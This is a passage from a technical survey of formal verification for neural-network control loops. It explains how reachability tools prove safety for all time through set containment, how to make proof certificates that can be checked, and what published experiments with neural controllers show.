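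Enlarging a set too much can make it include unsafe states. If the states below −0.22 are unsafe, the enlarged interval $S = [-0.25, 0.3125]$ overlaps them. Enlarging only to −0.21 would work, but the tool can also keep $S$ and compute one more step. Since $F(S) \subseteq S$, each further application of $F$ gives a set inside the previous one. Two steps after $S$, the lower end is −0.2125, so the state stays above that value from step 6 onwards. The original, unenlarged sets cover steps 4 and 5 and are also safe. $S$ itself may therefore overlap the unsafe set, as long as these other sets do not.

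Müller and colleagues' tool proved the desired property for 30 of the 100 images when it could keep tightening the set after containment, and for none when the final set itself had to pass the containment test. Their theorem covers only the value the network settles on, but a control loop also requires checking the steps in between.

Enlarging the set too much can also take it outside the region where the controller contracts. Take the plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$ and a network that outputs $u = -0.7x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1 and saturates at ±0.7 outside that range. The interval $[-r, r]$ is invariant for every $r$ from 0.2 to 3. For $r = 4$ the controller is too weak, and the next interval grows to $[-4.2, 4.2]$. A tool that keeps doubling its enlargement can therefore skip every invariant interval.

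### Widening in program analysis

Program analysis tools face the same problem, because a program loop can also keep producing new values. Their standard remedy is widening. Monniaux and Gonnord (2011), in *Using Bounded Model Checking to Focus Fixpoint Iterations*, give the usual rule for intervals. An endpoint that has moved since the last round becomes infinite, and one that has not moved stays the same. Each endpoint can jump only once, so the analysis must stop.

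This rule gives too large a set on the scalar loop. The smallest interval containing $[1, 2]$ and its successors is $[0.4, 2]$. The lower end has moved, so widening gives $(-\infty, 2]$, which is invariant but cannot prove safety if any low values are unsafe. Analysers then apply narrowing, which recomputes the set from the initial states and the successors of the widened set, but here it gives $(-\infty, 2]$ again.

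Monniaux and Gonnord found the same failure in a simplified piece of industrial code, where an index runs from 0 to 99 and then starts again at 0. Widening gives $[0, \infty)$, and narrowing does not tighten this interval, because the program may also leave the index unchanged in any iteration. A known fix is to widen to a threshold first. The code compares the index with 100, so the analyser tries 99 as the upper bound before infinity.

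For a control loop, the safety limit can be the threshold. If the states below −1 are unsafe, the tool tests $[-1, 2]$. This maps to $[-0.6, 1.1]$, so the first attempt succeeds. Narrowing then tightens the invariant interval to $[-0.6, 2]$, $[-0.4, 2]$ and so on.

Unlike widening, enlargement does not guarantee that the sequence will end. Widening forces a growing sequence to end but may produce an unbounded set. Müller and colleagues use enlargement for sequences in which no set contains another.

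Once either method has found one invariant box, more are easy to find. Harapanahalli and colleagues obtain their shrinking boxes by treating the corners of a box as the state of a larger system and running that system forward. Running it backward expands the box, which extends the proof to more starting states as long as the expanded box still passes the invariance condition.

### Checkpoint sets

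If the containment test is the bottleneck, the tool can keep a few earlier sets in a shape that makes containment easy to test, and compare later sets only with those. For example, at every tenth step it can replace the current set with a box around it, store the box as a checkpoint and continue from the box. If the initial set counts as the first checkpoint, a run of 50 steps then needs 150 comparisons instead of 1,275, and each one uses the closed formula for boxes.

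The boxes also reduce the number of generators. In the earlier 12-dimensional example, which gains 12 generators per step, the set would have at most 132 generators instead of 612.

The drawback is that each box adds corners, which the loop takes time to shrink away. For the loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% per step, starting from $[-1, 1]^2$, boxing every set makes the half-width grow by 27% per step. Boxing only the set at step 1 gives a half-width of 1.27, and two exact steps later the set is upright again with half-width 1.03, inside the checkpoint. Müller and colleagues also found that each simplification enlarged the set but later steps tightened it again, with negligible loss of overall precision.

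For some loops no box can work, however rarely the tool uses one. A parallelotope, for which the exact test is also cheap, may still succeed. Consider

$$p^+ = p + v, \qquad v^+ = -0.08p + 0.1v.$$

The loop's eigenvectors are $(1, -0.1)$ and $(1, -0.8)$, which it scales by 0.9 and 0.2. The parallelogram with these two generators therefore shrinks at every step, whereas no box with a nonzero velocity is invariant here. For a nonlinear loop, the eigenvectors of its linear approximation near the target are reasonable candidates for the generator directions if they are real. Müller and colleagues instead derive the directions from the set itself, using principal component analysis to find those in which its generators spread most.

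A template polyhedron can have more sides than a parallelotope and so fit better, at the price of one comparison per side.

### Removing coordinates that drift

Neither enlargement nor checkpoints help if a coordinate keeps moving in one direction. The remedy is to analyse a smaller state $z = Tx$, where the matrix $T$ drops the drifting coordinates or combines them into a quantity that settles. The reduced loop is

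$$G(z) = \{\, Ty : y \in F(x) \text{ for some } x \text{ with } Tx = z \,\}.$$

The reduction allows every next value of $z$ that any matching full state could produce. If the reduced sets close and none of them contains $Tx$ for an unsafe $x$, the full loop is safe for all time. The reduction is always sound, but it loses precision unless the next value of $z$ depends on $x$ only through $z$.

The cruise controller of Bacci and colleagues satisfies this stronger condition. The car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the network's only inputs are the gap and its own car's speed. The two speeds determine how the gap changes, so the cars' absolute positions don't affect safety. With boxes, the computed gap reached zero and the proof failed. Octagons bounded the gap but produced an endless series of sets along the road. The template that worked bounds the gap, the speed difference,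 the speed of the car in front and the acceleration of the controlled car, but leaves the positions unbounded.

In another of their examples, a cart that balances a pole, the template bounds only the pole's angle and angular velocity, but the network also reads the cart's position and velocity. The analysis must therefore allow for the network's response to every possible cart position and velocity, which makes the sets larger. The encoding of the network also needs a finite upper bound $M$ on the value of every neuron. If a neuron gives the cart's position any weight, a cart far enough away can push that neuron's value past $M$. As described, the encoding leaves such states out, so the proof covers only carts that stay within the range $M$ allows. Bacci and colleagues write that the bound does not restrict the states, which is true for the cars, whose network never reads the absolute positions,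 but not for this cart if a neuron uses its position.

Designers can avoid this problem by giving the network relative quantities as inputs. If a network takes two absolute positions instead, designers can quickly check whether the two positions' weights sum to zero in every first-layer neuron. If they do, only the difference between the positions enters the network.

More generally, the condition is a symmetry requiring that shifting the state by $c$ must shift all its successors by $c$. According to *A Hoare Logic for Symmetry Properties* (2025), engineers often argue for symmetries informally, with phrases like "without loss of generality". The paper gives rules for proving from a program's code that shifting the input shifts the output to match.

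In *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications*, Sibai and Mitra (2020) use symmetry to analyze a robot that drives from waypoint to waypoint. The robot's steering depends on the angle between its heading and the direction to the waypoint, which stays the same if robot and waypoint shift together. They therefore measure the robot's position from the current waypoint and merge all waypoints into a single mode. The reach set of the merged model can stay bounded and close even if the route never ends.

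The safety check becomes harder because obstacles are fixed on the map, so the tool has to determine whether any of the shifts would move the reach set onto one. The merged model also combines the transitions at all waypoints, so it may contain sequences of turns that the real route does not, and these extra sequences can make the proof fail.

The same idea works for clocks and angles. If the controller only checks whether ten seconds have passed, all later clock readings are equivalent, so the model can cap the clock at ten. A heading can restart at zero after each full turn if the network responds identically to headings a full turn apart. But if the unsafe set depends on the drifting coordinate, as it does for a cart that must not pass −50, dropping that coordinate makes a proof impossible.

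### Closing one piece of the initial set first

Everett and colleagues found that cutting a large initial set into pieces tightens the bounds on the network, but it also multiplies the number of runs. If one piece closes early, the tool can skip much of that extra work, because it has to follow the other pieces only until they enter the closed sets.

Karimi and colleagues used this method for their race car, which plans its path from its current sensor readings without a map. A laser scanner detects the nearby walls. The planner computes the curve of points equally far from the nearest walls and picks the point on it at a fixed distance $\ell$ from the rear axle. The car then uses a geometric rule to steer towards that point.

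They first proved that the car picks the same point as it would with a full map. Let $L$ be the distance between the axles, $m$ and $M$ the smallest and largest widths of the track, $R$ the scanner's range and $D$ the smallest distance between scanner and wall. The conditions are

$$R > M, \qquad R > L + \ell + \tfrac{M}{2}, \qquad D^2 \ge (L + \ell)^2 - \tfrac{m^2}{4}.$$

The first two ensure that the relevant walls are in range, and the third that no other wall hides them. On each straight piece of the track, the heading $\theta$ relative to the centre line then follows

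$$\dot\theta = \frac{2v}{\ell^2}\Big(-\sqrt{\ell^2 - y^2}\,\sin\theta - y\cos\theta\Big),$$

where $v$ is the speed and $y$ the distance from the centre line. The model switches to the next piece when the circle of radius $\ell$ around the rear axle meets it. The states where this happens lie on an arc, which is awkward for reachability tools, so they enclosed the arc in a convex polygon and let the model switch anywhere inside it. This adds behaviour but never removes any.

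On the first track, CORA handled starting positions within 0.3 of the origin in both coordinates and headings within 0.2 of straight ahead. Two other tools, Flow\* and C2E2, gave much looser sets. When the starting positions ranged from −0.8 to 0.6 in both coordinates, CORA failed as well. The partitioning algorithm then kept dividing this square until one piece closed, with positions within 0.2 of the origin. It cut the rest into pieces of a chosen width and stopped following each piece once its sets lay inside those of the closed piece. This proved safety for the whole square, which has about 12 times the area of the closed piece.

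Their algorithm compares the two runs at the same step. Comparing with every closed set in the same mode would also be sound, and it would detect containment for a piece that follows the same path a little earlier or later.

The closed piece can be chosen independently of the initial set. In the scalar loop, the interval $[-0.3, 0.3]$ maps to $[-0.25, 0.25]$, so it is invariant. From $[1, 2]$, the reach set at step 5 is $[-0.1625, 0.25625]$, which lies inside that interval, so the run can stop there without enlarging any set. Choosing the piece this way is often better than taking a small piece of the initial set near the target, because sets that start too small can grow forever.

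The number of pieces is the main limit on splitting. Halving every coordinate of a 12-dimensional set gives 4,096 pieces, so it is better to split only the coordinates that loosen the bounds most. Karimi and colleagues split the positions but not the heading. Splitting also doesn't help on the sharp turns, where CORA failed even for small initial sets. If the loop can settle in several places, each needs its own closed set.

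### Tightening the enclosure step

If even small pieces diverge, the tool needs better bounds on each step. The first improvement is to bound plant and network jointly. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) begins by trapping each control input $u_j$ between two affine functions of the state, $L_j(x) \le u_j \le U_j(x)$. For a plant $x^+ = Ax + Bu$ and a direction $d$, let $b = B^\top d$. The next set extends in direction $d$ by at most

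$$\max_{x \in E}\; \Big( d \cdot Ax + \sum_{b_j \ge 0} b_j\, U_j(x) + \sum_{b_j < 0} b_j\, L_j(x) \Big).$$

The signs of the $b_j$ determine which bound to use, so the expression is affine in $x$ and one linear program finds its maximum over a polytope $E$. Because $x$ ranges over the whole current set, the sequence remains stepwise and all the stopping rules still apply.

Bacci and colleagues go further and encode each neuron exactly, with an integer variable that records whether it is active. For a linear plant, the template is then the only source of over-approximation. However, the tool has to solve a mixed-integer program for each direction, control action and polyhedron in the current set. The enclosures are again stepwise.

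Bounding several steps at once can remove growth caused by the shape of the sets. In the rotating loop, two steps turn the plane by 90 degrees and shrink it to 81%. A box-based tool that bounds both steps as one map takes $[-1, 1]^2$ to $[-0.81, 0.81]^2$, which lies inside the starting box, so the sequence closes at once even though boxes computed one step at a time grow without bound. The tool must still bound the state after the first step, here by a box of half-width 1.27, and check that this box avoids the unsafe set.

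The stopping rules for mixed sequences, described earlier, then apply. If the tool computes every set directly from the initial set, only the return rule applies. If it works in blocks of several steps and starts each block from the whole set at the end of the previous block, the sets at the block boundaries can serve as outer sets, separately or as a union.

### From symptom to remedy

A few hundred simulated trajectories, run alongside the reachability computation, help to tell the cases apart.

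| What the run shows | Try first | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The overhang shrinks at every step | Enlarge a late set | Test a guessed invariant set around the target, then show that the loop enters it |
| Sampled points of the new set all lie in earlier sets | Test against the union, or run an exact test | Checkpoints in a cheap shape |
| One coordinate keeps moving while the others settle | Drop it or combine it with another | Change the network's inputs to relative quantities |
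| Small initial sets shrink but large ones grow | Split, and close one piece first | Joint bounds on plant and network |
| Even small sets grow while simulated trajectories stay together | Joint bounds | Another shape, or several steps at once |
| Simulated trajectories spread apart | Check whether the spreading coordinate matters for safety | Retrain the controller |

A sequence often fails to close for several reasons at once. For example, joint bounds may make the sets shrink, but the sets may still only approach their limit, so it is worth retrying a small enlargement after each of the other changes. The enlargement needed may be large, since at $\lambda = 0.99$ the end of the set must move out by 100 times the overhang. If the enlarged set reaches unsafe states, tighter bounds are likely to help more than enlarging again.

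## Turning a positive test into a proof that can be checked

Once a sequence closes, the tool reports that the loop is safe for all time. That report depends on many thousands of computations by complex software, and one wrong result can invalidate it. A reviewer can confirm the conclusion without trusting the software if the tool saves four things:

- the sets $E_0, \dots, E_k$, with every number written out exactly;
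- a certificate for each enclosure step, which proves that $F(E_j) \subseteq E_{j+1}$;
- a containment certificate for the final comparison;
- a certificate that each of $E_0, \dots, E_{k-1}$ avoids the unsafe set $U$.

A certificate is a list of numbers that makes a claim easy to check. Finding it may take hours of optimisation, but a small separate program, the checker, can confirm it with multiplications and additions.

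The alternative is to prove the tool itself correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this nearly infeasible for a mature network verifier. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for one component of the verifier VERAPAK, the engine that divides up the input region. Their proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that analyse each part. According to Hellwig and colleagues, nobody has formally verified a zonotope reachability tool.

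### Certificates for the enclosure steps

For a linear plant and a ReLU network, each side of the next set is a linear inequality, and the certificate shows how to derive it from inequalities already known. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, collects the known ones as $Av \le b$, where $v$ lists all the variables, including the neurons' values. Write $a_i \cdot v \le b_i$ for the $i$-th of them. To prove $c \cdot v \le \tau$, the tool supplies a multiplier $y_i$ for each, none of them negative, such that the multiplied inequalities add up to the one it wants or a stronger one:

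$$\sum_i y_i a_i = c, \qquad \sum_i y_i b_i \le \tau.$$

The cart from the first example starts with $0 \le p \le 1$ and $-1 \le v \le 1$. If $z$ is its neuron's output, the next velocity is $v^+ = v - z + w$. Adding the three inequalities

$$p + v - z \le 0, \qquad -p \le 0, \qquad w \le 0.1$$

gives $v - z + w \le 0.1$, which is the upper bound on $v^+$. All three multipliers are 1. The lower bound combines

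$$z - \tfrac23(p + v) \le \tfrac23, \qquad -v \le 1, \qquad p \le 1, \qquad -w \le 0.1$$

with multipliers $1, \tfrac13, \tfrac23$ and $1$, which gives $-v^+ \le 1.7666\ldots$ The tool may therefore store −1.77 as the lower bound, but not −1.76.

The first inequality in the second list holds only if the neuron's input stays between −1 and 2, so this range needs its own certificate. In a deep network, the checker has to work through the layers in order.

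If the analysis splits on whether a neuron is active, the proof becomes a tree. The checker confirms that the cases at each split cover every possibility, and each branch needs either a certificate for the bound or a proof that the branch is empty. A proof that a branch is empty uses the multipliers to combine its inequalities into a contradiction. For example, a branch that requires $p + v \ge 3$ is empty for the cart, because adding $p \le 1$, $v \le 1$ and $-p - v \le -3$ gives $0 \le -1$. Gokavarapu proves that with $d$ variables, such a contradiction needs at most $d + 1$ of the inequalities. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds a rule that merges certificates from several branches into one inequality that holds in all of them.

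These proofs can be extremely large, and a loop needs one for every step. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for removing facts that a verifier learned but its proof does not need. The best method shrank proofs by 37–82% and cut checking time by 30–88%, but verification took 7–20% longer.

It also helps to handle the network and the plant in separate parts of the proof. One part shows that the affine bounds enclose the network's output, and the other shows that every control within those bounds takes the plant's state into the next set. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a similar division for single networks, with one proof about a simplified network and another showing that the simplification covers the original.

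A nonlinear plant also needs certified bounds on its motion. Hellwig and colleagues enclose the motion in a polynomial plus an error interval, and prove the enclosure in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. For a double integrator, the proven bound on the position error after one control period is about $10^{-7}$. For a jet engine model, the error bound is about 0.03 for a variable that must stay within ±0.2. Rigorous bounds can therefore use up much of the margin that a containment test needs.

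### Checking a zonotope certificate

For two zonotopes, the containment certificate is the matrix $\Gamma$ from the linear program. It must satisfy $H\Gamma = [\,G \;\; c-d\,]$, and the absolute values of the entries in each row must sum to at most 1. Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, so the matrix they return usually satisfies the equation only approximately.

Take the earlier hexagon and rectangle, which share a centre:

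$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.1 \\ 1.2 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best $\Gamma$ contains the fractions $\tfrac{23}{30}$ and $\tfrac{13}{15}$, which have no finite decimal or binary form. Rounded to four digits, it is

$$\tilde\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7667 & 0.1 \\ 0.7667 & -0.1 \\ 0.8667 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row sums are all 0.8667, but the first column of $H\tilde\Gamma$ is $(1.20005,\, 1.20005)$ instead of $(1.2,\, 1.2)$. Strictly speaking, $\tilde\Gamma$ is a certificate for a slightly different rectangle. The residual is

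$$R = G - H\tilde\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} -0.00005 & 0 \\ -0.00005 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To correct it, the checker needs a matrix $K$ with $HK = I$, which builds each coordinate direction from the outer generators. Here the first two outer generators are the coordinate directions, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The corrected matrix $\tilde\Gamma + KR$ satisfies the equation exactly, because $H(\tilde\Gamma + KR) = H\tilde\Gamma + R = G$. The correction lowers the two entries of 0.7667 to 0.76665. The new row sums are 0.86665, 0.86665 and 0.8667, all below 1, so the rectangle lies inside the hexagon.

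The checker can also skip the correction and bound its effect. No row sum can grow by more than $\|K\|_\infty \|R\|_\infty$, so containment holds if

$$\|\tilde\Gamma\|_\infty + \|K\|_\infty \|R\|_\infty \le 1.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.86675. Hellwig and colleagues proved a rule of this kind in KeYmaera X, which then has to check only arithmetic with fractions. Solving the linear program in exact arithmetic would leave no residual, but they say this is orders of magnitude slower. Their rule allows a residual in the generators but requires the equation for the centres to hold exactly. Treating the centre difference as one more column, as here, lets the same correction handle residuals in both.

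The equation $HK = I$ must also hold exactly. The checker can select $n$ independent columns of $H$ and use fractions to invert the resulting square matrix. If the outer zonotope is flat, no such $K$ exists, and the tool has to thicken the set slightly before computing the steps that follow.

### Why 0.9999999 may not be below 1

Suppose the outer set is a box with half-widths 1 and 0.001, and the inner set is a box with the same centre and half-widths 0.5 and 0.0010005. The inner box is 0.05% too tall, so containment fails. A solver that tolerates errors of up to $10^{-6}$ in each equation may still return

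$$\tilde\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9999999 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its norm is below 1, and its residual is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. But $K$ has an entry of 1000 because the outer box is very thin in the second direction. The correction therefore adds 0.0005 to the second row, which raises the row's sum to 1.0005, and the check correctly fails.

A reported value of 0.9999999 leaves a margin of $10^{-7}$, which is enough only if $\|K\|_\infty\|R\|_\infty$ is smaller than that. Thin sets and state variables in badly matched units both make $K$ large. Rescaling the coordinates so that the outer set has about the same width in each doesn't change containment and often helps the solver.

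Rounding error in the row sums is less of a concern in double precision, the usual 64-bit format. For 613 entries whose absolute values sum to about 1, it is below $10^{-13}$. In 32-bit single precision it can reach about $4 \times 10^{-5}$, far more than the margin. A checker avoids the problem by rounding every intermediate sum upwards or by using exact fractions, since every ordinary floating-point number is a fraction.

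If a certificate fails narrowly, the tool can tighten the solver's limit on row sums from 1 to 0.999. If no matrix meets this limit, the tool can enlarge the earlier set or compute another step.

Raising the tolerance is the wrong response, because the test may then report a containment that does not hold. *Manual v2026*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, explains that CORA's containment function has a tolerance setting to counteract floating-point errors. The higher it is, the more readily the function accepts points near the boundary as inside. The function also returns a value, `cert`, but this only indicates whether CORA could settle the question and is not a matrix that other software can check.

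### Showing that each set avoids the unsafe states

If the unsafe set is convex, a single direction can prove that a zonotope avoids it. Suppose the unsafe states form the square $1.2 \le x_1 \le 2$, $-2 \le x_2 \le -1.2$, and the hexagon above is centred at 0. The hexagon reaches 1.5 in each coordinate, so its range overlaps the square's in both, and comparing coordinates can't show that the sets are disjoint. But $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 2 in the hexagon and at least 2.4 in the square, so the direction $(1, -1)$ is a certificate. The checker needs only the support function to verify it. An unsafe set made of several convex parts needs one direction for each part.

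### Where rounding enters

Every enclosure step multiplies and adds thousands of rounded numbers, and some network verifiers account for the rounding error. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a mode that rounds each operation in the most pessimistic direction. This mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) replaces each coefficient with an interval, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

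With certificates, rounding during the search can't produce a false proof as long as the checker is reliable, because a bad bound fails the check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker built into Marabou, a well-known verifier, itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that researchers have since written a checker in a language that also let them prove it correct.

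Rounding has caused verifiers to certify networks wrongly. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately searched for images close to a network's decision boundary and found some that the running network misclassified, although the verifier MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network with weights so large that rounding wiped out one of its signals in MIPVerify's calculation. MIPVerify could then certify a false property with each of three common solvers. Borderline cases can arise even in ordinary use of a reachability tool, since a slowly closing sequence may first pass the test with a containment factor only just below 1.

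The deployed network also rounds, and the rounding error depends on the order in which numbers are added. In double precision, $(10^{20} + 1) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1$ gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs.

In a control loop, we can bound this difference by some $\delta$ and treat it as a disturbance on the control input. For the loop $x^+ = 0.5x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ widens the smallest invariant interval from ±0.2 to only ±0.20002. If the controller chooses among a few commands, a tiny difference can switch the command, so the analysis must follow both commands near a tie. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as another way to avoid floating-point error, but the proof must then be about the quantised network.

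### What the finished proof assumes

The certificates prove that, in the model, the loop never reaches $U$ if the state starts in $X_0$ and every step follows $F$. For this proof to apply to the real system, the assumptions behind $F$ must hold for as long as the system runs.

The plant model must allow every next state that can occur, including those that appear as parts wear. CORA (2025) can now identify a model from data and establish reachset conformance, meaning that the model's reach sets contain the recorded measurements. This does not guarantee that the model covers conditions missing from the recordings.

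Disturbance bounds are harder to justify over unlimited time than over a short horizon. If a gust exceeds its bound in one step out of a million, and the controller acts ten times per second, such a gust occurs about every 28 hours. In the loop above, a disturbance of 0.15 can push the state from 0.2 to 0.25, which is outside the invariant interval. The guarantee then no longer holds until the state returns to the interval.

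The analysis so far assumes that the network receives the true state, but a real network receives measurements. If the sensor is off by up to 0.05, the same loop becomes $x^+ = 0.5x - 0.5\eta + w$ with $|\eta| \le 0.05$. Its smallest invariant interval grows from ±0.2 to ±0.25, so a proof that ignored the sensor error would be wrong. If a filter averages past readings, the state must also include the filter's memory.

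The proof covers only one exact list of weights, together with any input scaling and output limits, so a retrained or compressed network needs a new proof. After a small change, the tool can try to find new certificates for the old sets before starting a new search.

Hellwig and colleagues have not yet automated the whole chain for their own examples. They transferred results from CORA to KeYmaera X by hand, which they list as a limitation, and they compared the final zonotopes by eye, although their rule could have supplied a formal proof. In these examples, they also certified ranges of permitted control inputs instead of a particular neural network.

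### A reviewer's checklist

1. Do the weights, input scaling and output limits in the proof match the deployed controller exactly?
2. Does $E_0$ contain all of $X_0$, and does the state include every delay, mode and filter?
3. Does each step's certificate start from the whole stored set $E_j$?
4. Does the stopping rule allow the outer set used in the final comparison?
5. After correction, does $H\Gamma$ equal $[\,G \;\; c-d\,]$ exactly, with no row sum above 1?
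6. Does every set avoid $U$, including the start-up sets and the motion between control instants?
7. Does the checker use fractions or outward rounding throughout?
8. Do the disturbance bounds cover sensor error and the deployed network's rounding?
9. What evidence supports the plant model and the bounds, and for how long does it remain valid?

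## What experiments with neural controllers have shown

Most of the evidence on using containment to prove neural control loops safe comes from a single paper. Bacci and colleagues trained 39 controllers by reinforcement learning for three simulated tasks and tried to prove each one safe for all time. A few other groups have also used containment on neural loops, mostly small ones, but the main tools and the yearly competition still check safety over fixed time horizons.

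### Three tasks and 39 controllers

In the first task, the controller keeps a ball bouncing. The ball keeps 90% of its speed at each bounce, and every 0.1 seconds the controller either hits it downwards, adding 4 metres per second, or does nothing. In the second, the controller follows a car driving at constant speed and can only accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared. In the third, the controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and must keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright.

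Each network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons (32 for the ball) and one output per action. The controller takes the action with the highest output.

The tool stores each set as a union of template polyhedra. The mixed-integer programs described earlier compute the next set, which gains one polyhedron for each combination of an old polyhedron and an action that can occur. The cart-pole's equations are nonlinear, so the tool divides the ranges of angle and angular velocity into small intervals, bounds the equations on each, and uses more integer variables to select the interval.

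A run ends with a proof once the union rule holds, or without one if a reach set overlaps the unsafe states. Bacci and colleagues counted how many trained controllers, which they call agents, the tool proved safe within 300 seconds on a four-core machine. The averages cover only successful runs.

| Task | Template | Proved safe | Average closing step | Average number of polyhedra | Average time |
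|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | Hand-made | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, noisy observations | Hand-made | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 s | Hand-made | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 s | Hand-made | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

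Containment usually took far more steps to reach than a typical finite-horizon check covers. Cruise control without noise took 467 steps on average, or about 47 seconds of driving. The unions of polyhedra still stayed manageable. With two actions, the number of polyhedra could double at every step, but the ball's final union had only about two per step after the tool removed redundant ones.

On the ball task, octagons reached containment 34 steps earlier than boxes on average but took seven seconds longer, because each octagon needs eight optimisations and each box only four. Bacci and colleagues saw no notable difference between the two shapes. Neither shape was enough to prove any agent safe on the other two tasks.

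The cart-pole loops closed after 0.027 seconds of simulated time with the shorter time step, compared with 2 seconds with the longer one. Bacci and colleagues conclude that short time steps make invariants easier to find. This is plausible, since the pole moves less before the controller can react, but the success counts differ by only one agent. Changing the time step also changes the loop, so a proof for a controller that acts 1,000 times per second does not cover one that acts 50 times per second.

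They also tried a simpler method, which uses the network alone to compute the range of observations for which each action is possible, then analyses the plant with those ranges as switching conditions. It failed for every agent, probably because a separate range for each observation loses the relation between them. For example, a cruise controller that brakes when the gap is short for its speed may brake at almost any gap and at almost any speed, so the ranges allow both actions nearly everywhere.

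### Cruise control with three templates

Bacci and colleagues compared templates on one cruise controller, trained with a reward for keeping a distance of 10 metres. With boxes, the computed gap shrank to zero. With octagons, the analysis never reached containment because the positions keep growing. It did reach containment with a hand-made template that leaves out the positions.

Boxes can fail here even if the tool bounds the network perfectly. Suppose the car in front is between 100 and 110 metres along the road, and the controller holds the gap at exactly 10 metres. The controlled car is then between 90 and 100 metres along the road. A box stores these two ranges separately, so it also contains the state in which both cars are at 100 metres.

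A person had to work out the hand-made template by reasoning about the task, which makes the method less automatic. But this had to be done only once per task. The same eight directions worked for all 22 cruise controllers, which Bacci and colleagues had trained with different random seeds and two reward functions.

The starting values printed for the 22 cruise controllers contradict the results. The front car starts 40 to 50 metres along the road at 28 metres per second, and the controlled car starts 0 to 10 metres along it at 36 metres per second. The gap can therefore be as small as 30 metres, closing at 8 metres per second. Even under constant braking, the controlled car takes eight seconds to slow to the front car's speed, and the gap shrinks by about 32 metres in that time. No controller could prevent this crash, yet the table lists 20 proofs of safety. A misprint seems more likely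 than a fault in the tool, because Bacci and colleagues also remark that an agent that always brakes is trivially safe. The starting values in the published code are worth checking before relying on these 20 proofs.

### What an unproved agent means

The tool failed to prove safety for two of the 22 cruise controllers without noise and for 17 with it. In each failure, either the tool ran out of time or its enclosures intersected the unsafe states, possibly only at states the loop never reaches. The published table does not separate these two cases, and neither shows that a controller is unsafe.

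Once the observations were noisy, the tool could prove only a small fraction of the agents safe with this template in 300 seconds. This doesn't support the stronger claim by Bacci and colleagues that only a small fraction "remain safe". The noise was at most 0.05 in both the gap and the speed, which is tiny compared with gaps of tens of metres, so many of the 17 agents may well be safe. Noise also makes the analysis harder, because the tool has to follow both actions near every switching boundary.

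The averages for the noisy runs can also mislead, by making noise seem to help the sequence close. The average closing step fell from 467 to 226, probably because only the agents that close early finished within the time limit and the slower ones were left out of the average. Successful runs without noise took 171 seconds on average, so some of the failed runs may have needed more than 300 seconds.

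Simulation can settle some of these cases, since a single simulated crash proves an agent unsafe. CORA's entry in the yearly competition simulates random runs first and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the requirement. If an agent survives thousands of simulations, it is worth trying a longer time limit or another template before calling it unsafe.

### Other neural loops that closed

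Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran a reachability analysis until it found no new states. They studied two systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. One tells pilots to climb or descend, and the other tells them to turn. The original decision logic is a table too large for certified aircraft hardware. For the climb-or-descend system, replacing the table with neural networks cut storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. The networks choose the same advisory as the table only 94.9% of the time, so proofs about the table do not carry over to them.

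Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states into cells and used network verifiers to bound the advisories that the networks can give. They then followed the reachable cells from second to second until a collision cell became reachable or the set of reachable cells converged. All their experiments converged, and they proved both collision avoidance systems safe under stated limits on how the aircraft move. When they loosened those limits far enough, potentially unsafe encounters appeared.

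Convergence is possible because the state variable that tracks time counts down the seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation (or vertical separation, in the turning system) and then stays at zero.

Researchers also used cells to analyse the neural loop of the taxiing aircraft described earlier. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett completed the proof for their wheeled vehicle by comparing two enclosures directly, and they had trained the vehicle's network specifically to be verifiable.

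*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) makes containment the aim of training. The method fixes a safe set in advance and adjusts the network until every state in that set has its successor in the set too, so the return rule applies after a single step. The sets are hybrid zonotopes, in which some coefficients may only be −1 or 1, so one hybrid zonotope can represent a union of several convex sets. In the experiment, the safe set for a double integrator was a nonconvex union of two convex regions, and training succeeded after 625 iterations.

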